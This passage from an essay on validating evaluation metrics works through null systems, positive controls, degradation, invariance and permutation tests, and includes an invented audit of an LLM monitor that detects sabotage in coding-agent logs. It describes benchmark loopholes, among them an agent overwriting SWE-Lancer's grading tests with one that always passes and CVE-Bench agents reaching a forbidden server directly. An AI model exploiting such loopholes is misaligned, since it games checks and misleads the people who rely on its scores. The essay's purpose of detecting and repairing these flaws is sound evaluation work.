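The argument over such results predates the term "parasite feature". According to *Parasite Features*, Makelov and colleagues described *interpretability illusions* in 2024, in which one direction separates the inputs but doesn't affect the output, and another is normally dormant but can steer the output. A swap along a direction between the two changes the network's behaviour. Makelov and colleagues called this unfaithful because it relies on a part of the hidden state that later layers ignore.

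Wu and colleagues replied that a swap is not unfaithful just because it changes a part of the hidden state that later layers don't use. Suppose a network stores one variable in two units, and later layers use only the second. The hidden state is (−1, −1) for one value of the variable and (1, 1) for the other. The natural way to swap the variable is to change both units together. This swap correctly identifies what the network stored, even though later layers don't use the first unit.

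The reply shows that using an ignored direction is too broad a criterion. A better test in this simple case is to swap only the unit that later layers read. In cases like the one Wu and colleagues describe, that unit differs between the two inputs, so the swap still works. In the gender example, both sentences have −0.5 on the number direction, so swapping it alone changes nothing. The test is harder to apply when researchers don't know which direction steers the output, or when that direction overlaps with the one that separates the inputs.

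Sutter, Yao and colleagues object to joining two directions that the network does not connect. They accept that relying on an ignored direction is not the decisive fault, so their definition also covers directions that the network uses for something else, as a real model uses gender to choose between "he" and "she". They do not formally define what makes two directions causally unrelated, but they offer two signs: the directions represent unrelated concepts, or moving along one does not affect the boundary set by the other.

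Part of the disagreement depends on what researchers want to claim. The carry map reliably turns 91 into 81, which supports the limited claim that a swap can control the output. But the same map also succeeds with an amount of 3, which is strong evidence against relying on the score to claim that Llama normally adds by using the swapped variable.

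## How to test a metric before relying on it

The map that seemed to find a carry variable in Llama lost credibility once the same method also worked for absurd versions of addition. Evaluators can plan checks like this before they see a result, when nobody has a favourite number to defend. A workable order runs roughly from cheap to expensive:

1. Write down the claim that the score should support, and describe a system for which the claim would be false.
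2. Work out on paper what trivial systems would score, such as one that does nothing, one that flags everything, one that always gives the same answer and one that guesses.
3. Run null systems through the same code, data and judge as the real system.
4. Run a positive control, where the right answer is known because someone planted it.
5. Damage a good system in steps and check that the score falls.
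6. Change something that should not matter and check that the score stays the same.
7. Read the real system's score and compare it with the null systems' scores.

If the metric fails at any step, the evaluator repairs it and goes back to step 2, because a repair can create a new loophole.

The first step can change the whole evaluation. Yu and colleagues report that Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of hateful requests and 84.8% of sexual ones. If the claim is about harm in actual use, they multiply the share of requests the model did not refuse by how common such requests are. By that formula, about 0.007% of all queries are hateful requests that get through, compared with 0.9% for sexual requests, over 100 times as many. (Their own table lists 0.12% for sexual content, which does not match the formula.)

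The real score comes last because someone who has seen it and likes it can usually find a reason why a null system was unfair. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how language models explain themselves, fixed the reading order in advance. The researchers read the integrity checks first and the final endpoint last, and ran no unlisted analysis on the test data. They also set the number of test items at 200 before opening the data.

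### Planting something to find

Detecting a test that never finds anything takes a positive control, because negative controls only check cases where the test should find nothing. Research on adversarial examples offers a thorough positive control. An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give a different answer. Developers usually test their own defence by attacking it and report that the attack failed, but a badly built attack would fail even if the defence were weak.

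Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, planted adversarial examples to tell the two cases apart. They do the following for each test image:

1. Keep every layer of the defended classifier except the last.
2. Make many copies of the image with changes well below the permitted size, and at least one copy with changes of exactly that size.
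3. Train a new last layer that puts the original and the slightly changed copies in one class and the copies at the limit in another, without any mistakes.
4. Run the developers' own attack on this new classifier.

Every copy at the limit is now an adversarial example, so a competent attack should succeed. To pass, it has to succeed on at least 95% of images.

The original attacks failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences. One attack succeeded on only 4% of the test's images, because parts of the classifier that should have stayed fixed kept changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and gave the attack more steps, it passed the test, succeeding on 100% of images. The defended classifier's accuracy under attack then dropped from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

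Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious images. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass the test if the detector rarely flags anything. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added a reversed test, in which the attack has to find a planted example that the detector flags. One published attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the reversed one. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

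Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, random search also succeeded on more than 75% of images, so the planted examples were too easy to find. In the other, the attack worked, but the developers had designed it to push the classifier away from its own answer instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The planted classifier makes no mistakes, so the test could not expose this flaw.

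Zimmermann and colleagues recommend setting the difficulty by starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. Even a weak attack might pass an easy enough version, so the comparison with random search is essential.

An attack that fails the positive control can still be useful. Four of the stronger attacks that later broke these defences also scored below 95%. Failing the control undermines the claim that a defence has no vulnerabilities, but it does not cast doubt on any the attack finds.

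#### Planted algorithms and features

Interpretability researchers can plant a whole algorithm in a network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles a readable program, such as one that sorts tokens or checks parentheses, into transformer weights. *InterpBench* (2024) used 85 such compiled models as templates for training new transformers with known internal steps. These networks can also serve as negative controls, because researchers know which algorithms they do not run. An alignment method that finds one of those algorithms in such a network is too flexible.

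*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings from compiled networks may not carry over to normally trained ones. A method that fails on a compiled network has a clear problem, but passing is weaker evidence that the method works, because the compiled network may be an easy case.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial activations made from known features for testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Chanin used a version with 16,384 features to train SAEs that had room for only 4,096. The rarer features that did not fit were a useful negative control, because a metric should not reward an SAE for features it never learned.

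One metric, targeted probe perturbation, failed this control. It measures whether deleting a few SAE features harms a classifier for one category more than it harms classifiers for related categories. At its standard setting, the metric's rank correlation with the true quality of the SAEs' directions was −0.03 for features the SAEs could have learned and 0.42 for features they had no room for.

### Damaging a good system in steps

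Null systems test the bottom of a metric's range and positive controls test the top. Most real systems lie in between, so an evaluator also needs to know whether the score decreases steadily as quality decreases.

Checkpoints from a training run can be used to test a metric because they provide a series of worse and better systems. Chanin scored four SAEs at 28 points during training. With 500 features deleted, scores on both targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Spurious correlation removal scores also fell for two of the four SAEs at the metric's standard setting of ten features.

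Passing a degradation test is weak evidence for a metric if the damage is obvious. In *Litmus*, Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2026) corrupted ten outputs from each of three AI systems at five levels of severity. On answers to scientific questions, one automatically written grading guide scored 0.95 for sensitivity to the damage, but its grades for the undamaged answers correlated at −0.12 with whether those answers were correct.

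The guide was only part of the problem. A Claude model had applied it, and the correlation rose to 0.67 when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 applied it to the same answers. In either case, the degradation test did not reveal the problem. A better test would include damage about as subtle as the differences the metric has to detect, such as changing one number in an otherwise correct answer.

### Changing what should not matter

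An invariance test changes a system in a way that should not change its score. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by 2, replace negative results with zero, and then multiply by 3, so an input of 1 gives 6. Changing the weights to 20 and 0.3 leaves the output the same for every input.

*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) uses this kind of rescaling against metrics computed from a network's weights alone. One such metric is the largest eigenvalue of *W*ᵀ*W*, where *W* is a layer's weight matrix. In the tiny network, that eigenvalue is the square of the weight.

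| | First layer | Second layer | Average | Average of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 2 and 3 | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 1.79 |
| Weights 20 and 0.3 | 400 | 0.09 | 200 | 1.79 |

Rescaling by a suitable factor can make a layer's value arbitrarily high or low, so the value cannot measure how well the network works. Mason-Williams and colleagues add that averaging over the layers does not help. That is true of the plain eigenvalue but not of its logarithm, because when the logarithms are averaged, the increase in one layer cancels the decrease in the other.

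Rescaling does not change *α*, the main metric that Mason-Williams and colleagues criticise. It describes the shape of the distribution of a layer's eigenvalues, and its proponents regard values from 2 to 6 as a sign of good training. To test it, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of 96.8%, and then reset one layer at a time to its values from before training. Resetting the fourth layer lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, and the networks still gave the same answer for about 97% of images, but *α* often moved far outside the 2 to 6 range. When they instead filled a layer with new random weights, accuracy dropped to about the level of guessing, yet *α* sometimes stayed near 5.

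How much this test counts against *α* depends on what *α* is supposed to show. If it is supposed to show whether one *layer* is well trained, it should change when someone erases that layer's training. But the test does count against the claim that *α* predicts how well the whole network performs. In a more direct test of that claim, Mason-Williams and colleagues kept *α* within 2–6, 10–12 or 18–20 throughout training, and the networks reached similar accuracy in all three ranges.

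Joshi and colleagues apply the same idea to disentanglement metrics. They argue that a given encoder's score should not depend on how strongly the factors correlate. MCC fails this test because it rose as high as 0.97 for codes that mix all the factors when the factors were strongly correlated. The number of codes should not matter either, but DCI-D rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 for mixed codes as the number of codes per factor went from 1.5 to 10.

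### Comparing a score with a null distribution

A single null system may get a lucky or unlucky score. Running many of them gives a null distribution, the range of scores to expect when the property is absent. If *B* null systems have been run, the *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + *B*)

Reaching a p-value of 5% takes at least 19 null systems, and 1% takes at least 99. The null systems can be networks with different random weights. In a *permutation test*, the null systems are shuffled versions of the data, which usually take much less compute. Shuffling the labels keeps everything about the data except the link between inputs and labels.

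The count must include only independent units. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compares differences between models with differences between repeated training runs. Four runs can form six pairs, but the pairs share runs, so the *p*-value cannot go below 1/5. The paper therefore relies on the size of the effect and its replication in a second model.

Adding test questions does not make up for having too few training runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which studies models trained with random rewards, notes that 200 questions do not count as 200 training runs. It compares two conditions that share the same random seeds and calculates how often a difference at least as large would arise if each seed's result were equally likely to favour either condition. With five seeds, the differences can have 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible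 two-sided *p*-value is 2/32, or 6.25%. Even a perfectly consistent result would therefore miss the usual 5% threshold. Six seeds lower the minimum to 3.1%.

A baseline estimated from random choices adds its own uncertainty. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model trained on test data, found that its baseline varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the null distribution. If the two sources of error are independent, a result that seems three standard deviations above the null is only 1.6 to 1.8 above it. The paper recommends estimating the baseline with at least eight seeds and widening the null distribution accordingly.

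With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose random networks average 80% on some metric, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a trained network scores 82%. The gap is four standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the trained network has gained only 2 of the 20 points available above the random average. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the hard cases similarly, as effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a randomized network. A *p*-value alone doesn't show how large the gap is, so it helps to report the size as well.

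### A worked audit

The metric and numbers in this example are invented. A company has a monitor, a language model that reads the log of a coding agent's work and flags suspicious steps. The company wants to claim that the monitor detects sabotage, so its engineers take 200 logs of 40 steps each and insert one sabotaged step into each, somewhere between steps 3 and 38. The monitor scores a hit if it flags any step within two steps of the sabotage. The metric is the share of logs with a hit.

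Every log contains sabotage, so the metric cannot show whether the monitor also flags honest work. The engineers therefore claim only that, when a log contains sabotage, the monitor can locate it from what the agent did.

**Trivial systems on paper.** A monitor that flags all 40 steps scores 100%. The engineers therefore change the rule to count only the three most suspicious steps. Five of the 40 steps are close enough to count as a hit, so three random flags succeed with probability

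1 − (35 × 34 × 33) / (40 × 39 × 38) = 0.34

A null system that flags steps at random scores 34%, as calculated. A second null system flags steps 26, 31 and 36 in every log, which the engineers chose using a separate set of logs. It scores 52% because the engineers tended to insert the sabotage late.

As a positive control, the engineers test an oracle that flags only the step where the script recorded inserting the sabotage. It should score 100%, but it scores 96% because someone mistyped eight entries in the answer key. After the engineers correct the entries and rerun everything, the oracle scores 100% and the null scores hardly change.

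**Degradation.** When the engineers replace the oracle's flag with three random ones in a quarter, half and three quarters of the logs, the score falls to about 83%, 67% and 50%. Moving the flag by three steps drops the score to zero, but moving it by one or two leaves the score at 100%, so the metric doesn't distinguish an exact answer from a near miss. The engineers accept this because a human reviewer would read the neighbouring steps anyway.

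**Invariance.** Some software logs every command separately, which would turn the same 40 steps into 80. The five-step window would then cover half as much of the agent's work, and random flags would score 18% instead of 34%. The engineers therefore choose one log format and compare only scores that use it.

They now look at the monitor's score for the first time, and it is 71%. For a permutation test, they pair the monitor's flags for each log with the position of the sabotage in another log. This preserves the monitor's tendency to flag late steps but removes any link between its flags and what the agent did. In 999 shuffles, the average score is 47% and the highest is 58%, so *p* is 1/1,000.

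| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Three random flags | 34% |
| Monitor's flags, paired with other logs | 47% |
| Steps 26, 31 and 36 every time | 52% |
| Monitor | 71% |
| Oracle | 100% |

The monitor scores 71, which is 19 points above the best null system's 52. That lead is 40% of the 48 points between the best null system and a perfect score of 100. Sampling error on 200 logs is about 6 points either way, much smaller than the lead.

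The company can use the metric for the narrow claim as long as it publishes the 52% next to the 71%. It can't use the metric to claim that the monitor detects sabotage, because that claim would require honest logs and a count of false alarms. In the next version, the engineers should spread the sabotage evenly over steps 3 to 38. Three fixed flags could then cover only 15 of the 36 possible positions, so the best fixed-position system would score about 42%.

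### What published checklists changed

Two published checklists cover parts of this procedure, one for benchmarks that test AI agents (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and one for disentanglement metrics (Joshi and colleagues, 2026).

| | Agent checklist | Identifiability checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Null system | Compare with trivial agents | Score random or constant codes |
| Positive control | Supply a program that solves the tasks | None |
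| Main checks on the data | Verify the answers and keep them out of the agent's reach | Have at least ten samples per code when using MCC |
| Choice of metric | Depends on the kind of output | Depends on the number of codes and on whether factors correlate |
| Tried on | Ten published benchmarks | Codes that the researchers built |

Neither asks evaluators to damage a good system in steps.

Zhu and colleagues found that seven of the ten benchmarks had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended ability, or fail despite having it. Seven had scoring that could be wrong about whether an agent had succeeded, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The ten were popular benchmarks picked to cover a range of abilities, so these counts don't estimate how common the problems are in benchmarks generally.

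Testing with a null system, one that does nothing, would have missed some of the faults. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming work, the grading tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password. An agent that replaced them with a test that always passes would score 100% without solving anything. A null system would have left the tests intact, so its score would not have revealed the problem.

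OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, had the opposite fault. Changes to websites after its release broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section. Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. Since about 28% of the tasks were broken, the agent would have had to solve every one of them for the loss to be that large. Periodically rerunning a program that solves each task would have exposed the broken ones.

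Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, the cybersecurity benchmark that gave credit for just writing the word SLEEP. In trial runs, agents consistently passed the test for another attack, which requires making a web application contact a forbidden server. They could pass without attacking the application because they could reach the server directly. Blocking this route lowered success rates by 10%.

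Joshi and colleagues do not show how many of the papers that relied on MCC would have different conclusions under the identifiability checklist, and they leave a systematic study of trained networks to later work.

### Choosing the null system

The hardest decision in the procedure is which null system to use. Almost any metric looks good against one that is too weak. In the worked audit, comparing the monitor with random flags would have shown a lead of 37 points instead of 19.

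Even the fixed-position system may be too weak. An inserted step might stand out because its style differs from the rest of the log, whether or not it is harmful. To check, the engineers could insert harmless steps in the same way and see how often the monitor flags them. If it flags them nearly as often as the sabotage, the 71% mostly reflects how the engineers made the test.

A null system can also still have the property being measured. For example, a supposedly random SAE decoder can still turn partway towards real concepts. Randomizing part of a network carries the same risk. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that they could often fill a single layer of GPT-2 with random weights with little effect on its performance, so a metric that gives such a model a high score may be right.

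*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several kinds of null system for testing different things. A network with entirely random weights shows how much of a score comes from the design and the input. Randomizing one block shows whether the result depends on that block, and using a partly trained network shows whether it depends on the later stages of training. For a claim that a network learned something specific, the most informative null system is usually the one that most resembles the real network but lacks that thing.

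A metric can pass all of these checks and still not measure what it is meant to. Chanin notes that an arbitrary but repeatable calculation on an SAE's features could have little noise and separate SAEs well. Artificial data can catch some of these cases, but not for metrics that need real text, such as auto-interpretability scores.

The checks vary widely in how much compute they need. Working out trivial scores on paper needs none, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that shuffling labels or randomizing one block requires at most one extra run of the model per null. Training a new SAE on each of 19 random networks takes far more. An evaluator who can use only three such networks can't get a *p*-value below 25%, but can still report the gap. If the random networks score 50%, 52% and 51% and the trained one scores 90%, the gap is informative without a significance test.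 If the trained one scores 54%, the evaluator needs more random networks before claiming a difference.
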